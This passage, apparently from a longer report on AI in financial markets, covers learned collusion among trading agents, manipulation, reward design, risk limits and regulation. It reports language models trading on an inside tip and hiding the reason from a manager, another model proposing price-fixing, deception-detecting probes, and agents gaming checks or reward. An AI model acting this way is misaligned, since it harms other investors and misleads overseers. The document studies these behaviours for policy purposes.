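A price trigger works only if the price reveals how the speculators traded. When the noise traders' random orders had a standard deviation of 100 shares, they hid the speculators' trading, and almost no price triggers appeared. The agents still scored about 0.7. Dou and colleagues again forced one agent to trade aggressively for a round, and again it earned more at its rival's expense. This time the rival did not react, and the agent returned to small orders, even though it could have earned more by continuing to place large ones.

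The agent's table undervalued large orders because of the hot stove effect, which also led the Q-learning investors to redeem their fund shares. A random order of 100 shares moves the price by 0.2, which changes the profit on an order of 167 shares by 33 but on an order of 125 by only 25. Large orders therefore produce the worst losses, so the agent gives up on them too soon. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of price triggers.

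Mistaken caution also appeared at both low and high noise when ξ was only 5. With so few information-insensitive investors, the market maker focuses on inferring v from orders. Speculators must then trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, and the price reveals too little about their orders to serve as a trigger.

With many information-insensitive investors, collusion was strongest when noise was very low or very high. At intermediate levels, profits moved towards the competitive benchmark. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank conference, describes the agents as not colluding in this range.

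More accurate learning reduces the mistake, but the agents' owners would lose money if everyone adopted it. A smaller step size α makes an agent less sensitive to bad luck. The table shows two agents' scores in the noisy market.

| Step sizes of agents A and B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If one agent learns more accurately than the other, it gains a little, but the other loses most of its extra profit. If both learn accurately, both lose most of their extra profit. Dou and colleagues also let agents learn which step size to use, and found that the agents could settle on large step sizes that kept both profitable.

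### Who pays for the extra profit

Both forms of collusion made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, meaning less able to absorb random orders. Dou and colleagues measure how informative the price is by dividing the variance of the speculators' orders by that of the noise traders' orders. In the example, a full cartel would cut this measure by 44%.

The speculators' profits came from different investors depending on the amount of noise. The table gives average profits per round with ξ at 500.

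| Standard deviation of noise orders | Each speculator | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | 54.5 | 16 | −125 |

Most of these losses would occur even without collusion, because the speculators know v and the others do not. In the first row, where profits were about 10% above the competitive level, collusion accounts for only about 5 of each speculator's profit of 54. In Wharton's interview with Dou and Goldstein, *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein suggests that regulators could use such results to decide which investors most need protection.

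Adding competitors is a common remedy for a cartel. In the market with little noise, the collusion score fell as the number of speculators rose from four to nine. In the noisy market, the paper reports that the score rose with the number of speculators, although its theory predicts a fall. Adding speculators made prices more informative in both markets, so extra competitors can still help other investors even if the collusion score does not fall.

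### Market makers that stop undercutting

Agents can also keep prices high without punishing each other. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, had two Q-learning market makers quote prices to a million clients, one after another. Each client wanted one share and bought it at the lower of the two prices if that was less than the share was worth to them. Clients bought more often when the share's payoff was high, so a market maker had to charge extra to break even. In theory, competition between the two should bring the price down to this break-even level.

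The agents learned to charge more when well-informed clients posed a greater risk, but they also kept a profit margin. *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (HEC Paris, 2026), a summary by the three researchers, reports that the agents sometimes quoted almost twice the competitive price.

Colliard and colleagues designed the experiment to rule out tacit collusion. The margin persisted because the benefit of undercutting becomes harder to detect as prices fall. Suppose two market makers share clients equally, every client buys, and prices move in steps of 1 cent. At a margin of 10 cents, each market maker earns an average of 5 cents per client, and one that cuts its price by 1 cent earns 9 cents. At a margin of 3 cents, the same cut raises its average profit only from 1.5 cents to 2 cents.

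The gain is an eighth as large, so with the same amount of noise an agent needs about 64 times as many trials to detect it. By that stage of training, the agent rarely experiments.

Regulators sometimes reduce the tick size, the smallest step between prices, to make undercutting easier. In the simulations, however, a very small tick size could make prices less competitive, because the agents had more prices to try and tried each one less often. Adding more market makers brought prices closer to the competitive level.

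The agents were also quicker to raise prices than to cut them. When the risk from informed clients increased, the agents' profits fell and they switched to a higher price. When the risk decreased, their profits rose, which reinforced the price they were already charging.

Colliard and colleagues then let the market makers' owners choose how much their agents experimented. The owners did not compete to experiment more, because trying poor prices costs money, and when one agent learns to undercut, its rival eventually learns to undercut too, and both end up worse off.

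### Is this collusion or ordinary trading?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the finance writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling such behaviour collusion. He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say that their agents had no agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. The traders must earn more than they would in competition, and each must be able to gain in the short term at the others' expense by deviating. Goldstein defended this approach a few days before Brown's article appeared. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, quotes Goldstein as saying that a definition based on communication and coordination is "clearly not the way to think about it" with algorithms.

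Brown's objection is more convincing for mistaken caution than for price triggers. An agent that undervalues large orders passes up profit by mistake, and its rival does nothing to enforce that restraint. Colliard and colleagues describe a similar failure to learn and do not call it collusion. With price triggers, however, an agent that stops holding back faces a costly response, which is what economists usually mean by tacit collusion. Other investors lose in both cases, so a regulator has reason to care whatever the behaviour is called.

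The finance researcher Hao Yang, the discussant of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* at a workshop, raised more practical doubts about whether real traders would train their agents for so long, whether they would have enough observations, and how the agents would cope with changing markets. These are serious problems. For example, Dou and colleagues suggest that the asset could represent an option or futures contract about to expire, but with one such contract per trading day, 20 million rounds would take about 79,000 years.

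A firm would therefore have to train its agents in a simulator, where they would learn price triggers only if the simulator contained other learning agents. Shorter training might do less to prevent mistaken caution, because that comes from too little reliable experience. According to an estimate in HEC Paris' summary, market-making agents might need billions of trades to become more competitive, and the market would have changed by then.

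Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because the agents do not know whether they are in a laboratory. That is true of a Q-learning table, but the simulated market may still be unrealistic, which is Yang's concern. Researchers cannot yet settle the question with real market data because, as Goldstein notes, they do not know which traders use which algorithms.

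Yang also finds it encouraging that the agents behaved much as economic theory predicts, because public policies based on that theory should then remain largely valid. This is reassuring about some remedies, such as adding competitors, but less so about detection, because an investigator who looks for messages between traders would find none here.

### Learning to move a price

A trader can do more damage by pushing a price away from an asset's true value and profiting from the movement. In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm to search for profitable trades in an artificial market. The algorithm tries many strategies and repeatedly varies the most successful ones. It found manipulation to be the best strategy, although Mizuta had not designed it to manipulate.

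A program trained only on recorded prices could not have learned to manipulate the market, because its orders don't affect those prices. Developers have good reason to make a simulator's prices respond to orders, since otherwise the simulator understates the cost of large trades. But a program trained in such a simulator can also discover manipulation.

Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman studied a different kind of manipulation in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023). A financial benchmark is a published price or rate that determines payments under other contracts. In their simulation, the benchmark depended on trades in a market, and one trader also held contracts tied to it. Using reinforcement learning, this trader learned to give up some trading profit to move the benchmark, and it gained more on its contracts than it gave up. The other traders in the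 market did worse overall, and anyone on the other side of the contracts would have lost too.

How the objective treats risk can also affect manipulation. In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas found that a market-making algorithm manipulated the market's list of waiting orders more often when it had a higher tolerance for inventory risk. An inventory penalty that a firm adds for its own protection might therefore also reduce manipulation.

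*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market where some investors buy because prices have been rising. Informed agents with a planning module learned, without communicating, to trade aggressively together, creating a bubble, and then to sell together at those investors' expense. Goldstein, who worked on the same project, reports that the simpler Q-learning agents behaved differently.

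This kind of coordination is harder to sustain than restraint. Once a bubble is large, each agent has an incentive to abandon the plan, and if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish an agent that deviates. The planning agents overcame these problems with a more complex set of price triggers, and their strategies became destabilising when many investors followed price trends. Their goal was still profit, but better planning gave them a more harmful way to pursue it.

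### A language model with an inside tip

A language model may already know the market rules, and a firm can tell it to follow them. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research tested whether GPT-4 would obey them, in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. The model managed a simulated portfolio for a company that badly needed better results. After it failed to find promising trades, it received a tip about an unannounced merger.

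GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs, and then usually hid the real reason from its manager. It broke the rule less often under less pressure. A stronger instruction against insider trading also made violations less common, but did not eliminate them. The researchers had not trained GPT-4 to maximise trading profit, so the pressure came entirely from the situation described to it.

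GPT-4 is several generations old, so its rate of insider trading is not a good estimate for current models. Researchers have continued to use the scenario, though. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues included it in tests of a monitor that reads the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The monitor caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers across the tests when set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, but they considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

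In a 2026 test outside finance, a newer model broke a different market rule, the ban on price-fixing. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. When it competed with other models, it proposed that they all charge the same prices, and they agreed. The instruction practically invited ruthless behaviour, and the test doesn't show how often the model would fix prices under more careful instructions. Unlike the Q-learning speculators, these agents left a written agreement that an investigator could find.

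### Laws that depend on agreement or intent

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Dou and colleagues note that it covers financial markets. But traders who independently decide to hold back their trading have made no agreement. Requiring an agreement makes sense for people, who usually find it hard to sustain a cartel without talking to each other, but it works poorly for agents that can learn the same restraint from prices alone.

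US rules against market manipulation often require proof of a state of mind. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. A Q-learning table contains estimates of profit, and nothing in it corresponds clearly to an intent to cancel. A prosecutor could still try to show that the firm knew what its system was doing or recklessly ignored the danger. But a firm that never examines its system's behaviour may be harder to convict than one that does, so firms have a reason to avoid examining it.

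It can be hard to tell deliberate manipulation from clumsy pricing, even with good market data. *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’* (2026), which concerns pricing algorithms outside finance, argues that a regulator may be unable to distinguish a seller who prices naively from one who is manipulating the market, and concludes that rules to keep prices competitive must cover both.

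Some offences do not require intent. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits trades and orders that are likely to give misleading signals about an asset's supply, demand or price, or to hold its price at an artificial level. A regulator can act without proving that anyone meant to cause these effects, although a trader can defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. EU law also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls to prevent market abuse. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission can bring some fraud cases based on negligence alone.

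Rules based on effects are much better suited to an agent that creates a bubble or distorts a benchmark than to one that trades too little. No general rule obliges speculators to use all their private information, and a small order is not normally a misleading signal. An authority might do better to change the conditions that make restraint profitable. In the Wharton interview, Goldstein names several conditions that increase the capacity for collusion, including concentrated AI technology, control of data by a few firms, and similar algorithms. But collusion in the experiments survived large differences in step size, so similarity is not essential.

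A regulator with access to firms' trained agents could also test them, as Dou and colleagues did, by making one agent trade aggressively for a round and watching how the others respond. This could reveal a price trigger even without evidence of communication or intent. It would not reveal mistaken caution, because in that case the other agents do not respond. To detect that, the regulator would have to compare the agents' profits with what they would earn in competition, which is simple when v is known but very difficult in a real market.

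## Can rules and risk limits be written into the objective?

A developer who wants a trading agent to respect a rule can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks it. The developer can also train the agent to earn as much as it can while breaking the rule no more than a stated number of times, or leave the training alone and have a separate program stop forbidden orders before they reach the market. The choice matters most when breaking the rule is very profitable.

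### A penalty turns a ban into a price

Suppose a forbidden trade gains 10, the fine for making it is 50, and the authorities detect one such trade in ten. The expected fine is 5, so the trade still earns 5 on average, and an agent rewarded for profit after fines will learn to make it. A fine of 150 raises the expected cost to 15, and the trade then loses 5 on average. The agent has reason to stop only if

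fine × probability of detection > gain

Under this reward, a fine is a trading cost like any other. If a better opportunity raises the gain from the forbidden trade to 20, the trade becomes worth making again, even with a fine of 150. When legislators set fines, they rely on many people obeying the law even when they could profit by breaking it, but an agent trained only on profit has no such restraint.

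A higher fine also makes concealment more valuable. Suppose the agent can spend 5 to disguise the trade, which cuts the chance of detection to 2%. With a fine of 50, the disguised trade earns 4 on average and the open one earns 5, so the agent does better trading openly. With a fine of 150, the open trade loses 5 on average but the disguised one still earns 2, so the agent has a reason to hide the trade rather than give it up.

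Fines can also deter legal trades. If the authorities wrongly fine 2% of legal trades, a fine of 50 adds an average cost of 1 to each of them, and a fine of 150 adds 3. A legal trade that gains 2 is no longer worth making under the larger fine.

In a simulator, developers can often see every forbidden trade, so they can avoid some of these problems by penalizing the agent for each one, whether or not an authority would have noticed it. A penalty of 11 then deters a trade that gains 10, and disguising the trade achieves nothing. The penalty is also easier to learn. Under the legal fine, an agent that tries the trade 20 times with a 10% chance of detection each time has a 12% chance of never being fined, and might learn that the trade carries no penalty. But a firm that cares only about its own expected profit would prefer its agent to learn from the legal fine, because the agent would then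 break the rule whenever doing so raises expected profit.

### A limit on violations during training

With a constraint, the developer states how many violations are acceptable instead of guessing how large the penalty should be:

maximise average profit, subject to average violations ≤ d

A common method gives each violation a penalty κ and adjusts it as training goes on:

κ ← max(0, κ + η (violations − d))

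The penalty rises when the agent breaks the rule more than d times and falls when it breaks the rule less often. The number η sets how quickly the penalty changes. The agent is still penalized for violations, but the training procedure finds the penalty that keeps them within the limit.

An agent with a limit on its average number of violations learns to use the permitted ones where they earn the most. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities a year to break a rule, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the limit d is 2. The penalty per violation settles at about 98, and the agent makes only the two most profitable forbidden trades. If the most profitable violations also do the most harm, as they often do when one trader's gain is another's loss, cutting violations from 100 to 2 reduces harm by less than 98%.

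Setting d to zero removes the allowance. The penalty then rises until the agent stops breaking the rule in training, although it may still break it in situations the training data did not contain. The agent has to break the rule many times before it learns to stop, so this kind of training belongs in a simulator.

### Blocking an order outside the model

A block is a program between the agent and the exchange that checks each order and refuses any that break a rule, regardless of expected profit. For example, it might refuse orders for more than 10,000 shares, or any order for shares in a company about which the firm has inside information.

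| Control | Forbidden trade that gains 10 | Forbidden trade that gains 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 15 for every violation | Agent has no reason to make it | Agent makes it |
| At most two violations a year on average | Agent rarely makes it | Agent probably uses its allowance on it |
| Block outside the model | Program stops it, if it recognises it | Program stops it, if it recognises it |

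Violations can be hard to recognise. An agent that cannot place an order for 12,000 shares can place two for 6,000, so the program has to add up orders over time and across accounts. A spoofing order looks like an honest one until the trader cancels it, and no check on individual orders could detect tacit collusion. Blocks therefore work best for rules about quantities, prices and permissions.

A block can also disrupt a strategy that the agent learned without it. Suppose the agent learned to sell 50,000 shares in the last hour of the day, but the block allows only 10,000. The firm is left holding 40,000 shares overnight. If the block is present during training, the agent can learn to start selling earlier.

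The case for outside controls grows stronger as objectives become harder to check. FMSB (2026), a standards body for wholesale financial markets, says that AI allows trading firms to pursue "increasingly complex objective functions and tasks". It expects practical limits on how far the models' internal decisions can be explained, and recommends that firms put more effort into monitoring outputs and independent controls. This is sensible for a limit on order size, but less helpful if nobody can tell from the outputs that something is wrong. The firm then still needs to examine what it rewarded the model for.

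### When a risk limit becomes a target

Firms and regulators also limit risks that are legal but dangerous. A common limit uses value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding. Under a 99% VaR limit of 5, the chance of losing more than 5 must be at most 1%.

Suppose an agent must maximise its average profit within this limit and can choose between two strategies. The steady strategy earns 0.9 on average and never loses more than 4. The risky one gains 2 with 99.1% probability and loses 100 otherwise.

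| | Steady strategy | Risky strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Largest possible loss | 4 | 100 |
| 99% VaR | at most 4 | no loss |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | at most 4 | 34.7 |

The agent chooses the risky strategy, which has a 0.9% chance of a loss. That is just under the 1% that VaR leaves out, so the strategy's VaR shows a gain of 2. The limit also doesn't restrict the size of the bet. At ten times the size, the strategy gains 20 or loses 1,000, and its VaR still shows no loss.

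If the chance of a loss were 1.1% instead of 0.9%, the VaR would jump to 100. An agent that sells options can often choose how far prices must move before it has to pay out, so it can set the probability of a loss just below 1%. The limit then leads the agent to concentrate its losses in the part of the distribution that VaR doesn't measure, rather than keep them small.

A VaR limit can also discourage diversification. Suppose the agent puts half its money into each of two independent copies of the risky strategy. The chance of losing its whole stake falls from 0.9% to less than 0.01%, but the chance that at least one copy fails is 1.8%. A single failure would cost 49, so the VaR is now 49 and the portfolio breaks the limit even though it is safer.

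People subject to a value-at-risk (VaR) limit have changed how VaR is measured as well as what they hold. In early 2012, a JPMorgan trading unit in London exceeded its VaR limit and then adopted a new model that roughly halved its reported VaR. The unit went on to lose at least $6.2 billion, according to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 investigation. An agent that could influence how its firm estimates risk would have the same incentive to lower the estimate.

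### Basak and Shapiro's cautious investor

Even investors who dislike risk, unlike the indifferent investor in the example above, can misuse a VaR limit. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro studied risk-averse investors who choose the best portfolio they can under such a limit. These investors often took more risk than investors without a limit, and lost more when losses came.

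A small example shows why. An investor has 100 and wants to maximise the average logarithm of final wealth. For each of three possible outcomes, the investor can buy a claim that pays 1 if that outcome occurs. The VaR limit again requires the investor to finish with at least 95 in 99% of cases.

| Outcome | Probability | Price of the claim | Wealth with no limit | Wealth with a VaR limit | Wealth with a limit on the average shortfall |
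|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 0.50 | 120 | 107 | 106 |
| Poor | 39% | 0.48 | 81 | 95 | 95 |
| Crash | 1% | 0.02 | 50 | 45 | 70 |

Without a limit, the investor finishes with 81 in the poor outcome, which breaks the rule. To meet the limit, the investor buys more protection against that outcome. The limit doesn't restrict losses in a crash, so the investor pays for the protection partly by giving up wealth in a crash. A crash is also the most expensive outcome to insure, since a claim that pays out in a crash costs twice the crash's probability. The investor meets the limit but loses 55 in a crash instead of 50.

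Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the average size of the shortfall, valued at market prices, instead of its probability. The last column caps this value at 0.5. An investor left with 70 in a crash is 25 short of the required 95, and 25 × 0.02 = 0.5, which just meets the cap. The investor can no longer meet the limit by ignoring the size of the loss in the worst outcome.

Domenico Cuoco, Hua He and Sergei Isaenko raised a serious objection to this result in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (2008). Basak and Shapiro's investors face one limit on their wealth at a fixed future date, whereas firms recalculate VaR frequently. When Cuoco and colleagues modeled a trader whose VaR is recalculated continually, they found that the limit always reduced risk and made extreme losses less likely.

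This is a good reason for firms to recalculate VaR often. But prices in that model move without sudden jumps, so a limit on short-term VaR works much like a limit on volatility. The risky strategy in the earlier example can lose 100 in a single step, and recalculating its VaR before every step would still show no loss. A VaR limit therefore controls an agent less well if the agent can find trades with rare, sudden losses, such as selling options.

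### Why bank regulators moved to expected shortfall

In 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, began letting banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, it reviewed these rules, and in 2012 it proposed replacing VaR because VaR does not measure how large losses are beyond its threshold. The final standard, published in 2016 and revised in 2019, uses 97.5% expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases.

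For the risky strategy, the worst 2.5% of cases consist of 0.9% in which it loses 100 and 1.6% in which it gains 2:

(0.9 × 100 − 1.6 × 2) / 2.5 = 34.7

The change makes almost no difference for a portfolio whose returns follow a bell curve. If the average return is zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 times the volatility and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 times. The Committee could therefore keep requirements about the same for ordinary portfolios while raising them for those with rare, large losses. If the agent in the example had an expected shortfall limit of 5, it could hold only about a seventh of the risky strategy. That holding would earn an average profit of 0.16, so the agent would do better with the steady strategy.

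Expected shortfall still misses several things. It is an average, so it does not distinguish a large but survivable loss from a ruinous one. Suppose another strategy has a 99.9% chance of gaining 2 and a 0.1% chance of losing 920.

| | Loses 100 | Loses 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Average profit | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 34.7 | 34.9 |
| Chance that 250 trading days contain no such loss | 10% | 78% |

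The two strategies are almost identical by both measures, but a bank with capital of 500 would survive the first strategy's loss and not the second's. An agent whose reward included even a small bonus for avoiding frequent losses would choose the strategy that could bankrupt the bank.

Like the performance measures for trading systems, expected shortfall can't reflect a loss that is missing from the data. The last row shows that a year of independent trading days would probably not contain the loss of 920. The Basel rules reduce this risk by making banks base the calculation on a period of market stress, but this helps only if the next crisis resembles that period. Expected shortfall is also hard to check against results, because it is an average of losses that seldom occur. The rules therefore still require banks' models to be tested with VaR, by counting the days on which losses exceed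 it.

Under the Basel measure, a bank with a higher expected shortfall needs more capital, but it may take the risk if it has the capital. This requirement deters an agent only if the bank subtracts the cost of capital from the agent's reward. If the bank rewards trading profit alone, the agent will use as much capital as the bank allows. Countries have been slow to adopt the new standard, and the European Union postponed its version in 2024 and again in 2025.

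### The SEC's attempt to regulate what systems optimise

Capital rules and trading limits leave a firm free to choose its objective function. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule that came much closer to regulating the function itself. It applied to brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology when they deal with investors. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule was meant to stop firms from using such technology to influence investors' behaviour for the firm's benefit at the investors' expense.

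Suppose an adviser's system recommends the fund with the highest value of

score = client's expected return + w × firm's fee income

Fund A returns 5.0% to the client after fees and earns the firm 0.2%. Fund B returns 4.8% to the client after fees and earns the firm 1.0%. If the firm sets the weight w to zero, the system recommends A. If w is above 0.25, it recommends B. The client sees only the recommendation and can't tell what weight the firm has chosen.

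Under the proposal, a firm would have had to check whether its technology took the firm's own interests into account and, if so, whether it put them ahead of the investor's. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Telling clients about the conflict would not have been enough. The firm in the example could have set w to zero, or perhaps kept it at 0.1 if it could show that the recommendations stayed the same.

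A conflict of interest can exist without appearing in the formula. A broker might train an app to maximise the time clients spend on it. The objective contains no fees, but clients who open the app more often may also trade more, which earns the broker money. To find this conflict, the broker would have to examine the system's effects as well as its code. Reading the formula would not have been enough under the proposal, which would have required firms to evaluate uses of the technology that they could reasonably foresee.

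Critics objected mainly to the proposal's breadth. As *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* explains, it covered any relevant "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process." The SEC said this could include a spreadsheet if a firm used it to guide investment recommendations. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, called the compliance burdens "broad and prescriptive" and warned that they could discourage innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

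The criticism of the definition is persuasive. A simple spreadsheet is less dangerous than a system that learns how to keep each client trading, and a rule that treats them alike makes firms waste money on the spreadsheet. But a narrower definition could have excluded spreadsheets and kept the principle that a firm should know whether its system is trained to favour the firm.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, together with 13 others. The SEC's notice of withdrawal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that any future action in this area would start with a new proposal. Brokers must still act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. These duties apply to a biased recommendation like the one for Fund B. A broker's app that encourages frequent trading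 without recommending anything is harder to challenge under them.

### What EU law requires of trading algorithms

The European Union regulates how a trading algorithm behaves and leaves the choice of objective to the firm. The main law, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), has applied since 2018. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that keep their systems within suitable limits and prevent them from contributing to a disorderly market or being used for market abuse.

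A more detailed regulation, 2017/589, specifies many of these controls. Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must test that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working under stressed market conditions. It must run the tests in an environment separate from live trading, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the deployment. The firm must also review and validate its algorithms every year.

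Once an algorithm is trading, the firm must have blocks of the kind described earlier, including limits on the price, value and volume of each order and on the number of messages sent to an exchange. The firm also needs a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders. It must monitor trading in real time and run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation.

The testing duty comes closest to regulating the objective, but it depends on what the firm intended. If a firm rewards its agent for profit and the agent is profitable, the firm may see nothing unintended. It would then have to rely on its surveillance to find any market abuse, and surveillance detects known patterns better than new ones. Regulators can ask a firm to describe its trading strategies, limits and tests, so they could ask about a reward function, but the rules do not specify which reward the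 firm should use.

The law also requires market makers to do some things that a profit reward leaves out. A firm whose algorithm follows a market-making strategy must sign an agreement with the exchange and offer to buy and sell at competitive prices for at least half of the trading day, except in exceptional circumstances. The agents that Mohl and colleagues trained learned to avoid losses by hardly trading, so they would probably not have met this obligation. To comply, their developer would have had to include the duty to quote in the training or force the agents to post prices.

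### The IOSCO toolkit

Two international financial bodies published non-binding guidance on AI in 2026. One was the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets. Its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), released in May, offers supervisors tools that it describes as "practical, non-binding, non-prescriptive" and suitable for different systems of regulation. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) says the tools cover every stage of an AI system's life and every type of system, from older machine learning to AI agents.

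The toolkit therefore does not require any firm to use or avoid a particular objective. A national supervisor can use it when deciding what to ask a firm, but the supervisor's power to demand a change comes from national law. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026), IOSCO's next step is to review how firms handle governance, disclosure and record-keeping for AI. Good records would at least let a supervisor find out which objective a firm chose and why.

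The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some IOSCO members are also trying out AI systems that assess other AI systems. This could help with the number of decisions that need checking. However, the assessing system needs its own criterion, and an agent trained against its assessments could learn just to pass them, as the language models trained against a judge might have done.

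### The FSB's sound practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, wrote its guidance for financial institutions themselves. It published a draft for consultation in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version contains 12 voluntary practices and adds material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

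The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists reward hacking, or scoring well "without actually fulfilling the intended goal", among the reasons an AI agent might take wrong actions. It also warns that agents can set or change their own objectives as they learn from their surroundings, so an institution that approved an agent's original goal may not have approved the one it is now pursuing.

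Most of the FSB's remedies lie outside the objective. Institutions define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval, and they give the agent only the access its task requires. For agents that move money, the draft suggests human approval or two separate authorisations for transactions above a certain value, no direct access to payment systems, and a record of every transaction. An agent then cannot make an unauthorised payment alone, even if its objective would reward it for doing so.

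One bank in the draft already uses a control of this kind. Its agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them, but the bank's fraud analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped create or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The agent contributed to this fall, but the draft doesn't separate its effect from that of the bank's other measures.

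Human approval is only useful if reviewers sometimes refuse it. The FSB suggests investigating staff who consistently accept an agent's recommendations without changes, and using performance measures that reward careful review. A bank that pays analysts by the number of rules they approve gives them a flawed objective, which is the same problem they are supposed to catch in the agent. Human review also becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, since a single agent can take hundreds of steps towards one goal.

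The draft gives less guidance on choosing a good objective. It advises institutions to consider their business objectives when they select a system and, where possible, to set thresholds for acceptable performance before seeing the results. For agents, it recommends checking whether the steps were appropriate as well as whether the agent reached its goal. It also suggests recording how the agent interpreted success, which could help a firm notice that an agent told to "reduce complaints" had learned to make it harder to complain.

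These checks compare the agent's behavior with what the institution wanted. If a trading firm wants profit and its agent earns it by restraining competition, the agent has met the intended goal and has not hacked its reward by the FSB's definition. The FSB also asks boards to align their use of AI with the institution's standards of conduct and to consider the effects on customers and markets, but these practices are voluntary, and each institution decides how much weight to give those effects. According to the OECD's *Supervision of artificial intelligence in finance* (2026), its member countries already have appropriate rules for AI in finance, and the difficulty lies in interpreting and applying them. Supervisors would have to apply rules about conduct and risk to an agent's objective, a formula that those rules seldom mention.

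## Can financial stability be stated as an objective?

Trading limits and capital rules mostly apply to one firm at a time, but authorities also have to keep the whole financial system working. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that anyone can write down this macroprudential aim well enough for an AI system to pursue it.

Microprudential work has ample data and mostly clear goals, but systemic crises are rare, and each differs from the last in its details. Supervisors realised only after 2008 how much damage packaged subprime mortgages could do through the slices that banks had kept. The goals in a systemic crisis are also political, and they change as the crisis unfolds. Ministers usually take charge of a severe crisis, and governments change or bypass laws that stand in the way, as Switzerland did when it rescued Credit Suisse in 2023. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that an objective fixed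 beforehand will leave out things that turn out to matter.

They propose six criteria for deciding where authorities should use AI, and rate various tasks against them.

| Criterion | Fraud control and compliance | Failure of a small bank | Global systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Limited | Very rare or unavailable |
| Mutability: do the rules change with events? | Very little | Partly | Fully |
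| Objectives: can AI be given clear ones? | Clear | Clear | Complex and conflicting |
| Authority: who can decide? | One body | Mostly one body | Many bodies, in several countries |
| Responsibility: can people be held to account? | Mostly clear | Mostly clear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences: how bad are mistakes? | Small | Moderate | Very severe |

These ratings are judgements, and those in the first column seem too favourable. The Norwegian insurer had millions of claims but only 148 laundering reports, all unconfirmed. The middle column shows that a task can have a clear goal even with few past cases to learn from.

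### What an unstated requirement costs

People fill many gaps in an instruction without being told. Danielsson and Uthemann use EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat created and entered in a naval wargame in the 1980s, to show what happens when a program doesn't. EURISKO beat its human competitors by sinking its own slowest ships, which were holding back the rest of the fleet. The game gave no weight to the crew, since a human admiral would know to protect them. The organisers changed the rules after EURISKO's victories and eventually told Lenat that he and his program were not welcome.

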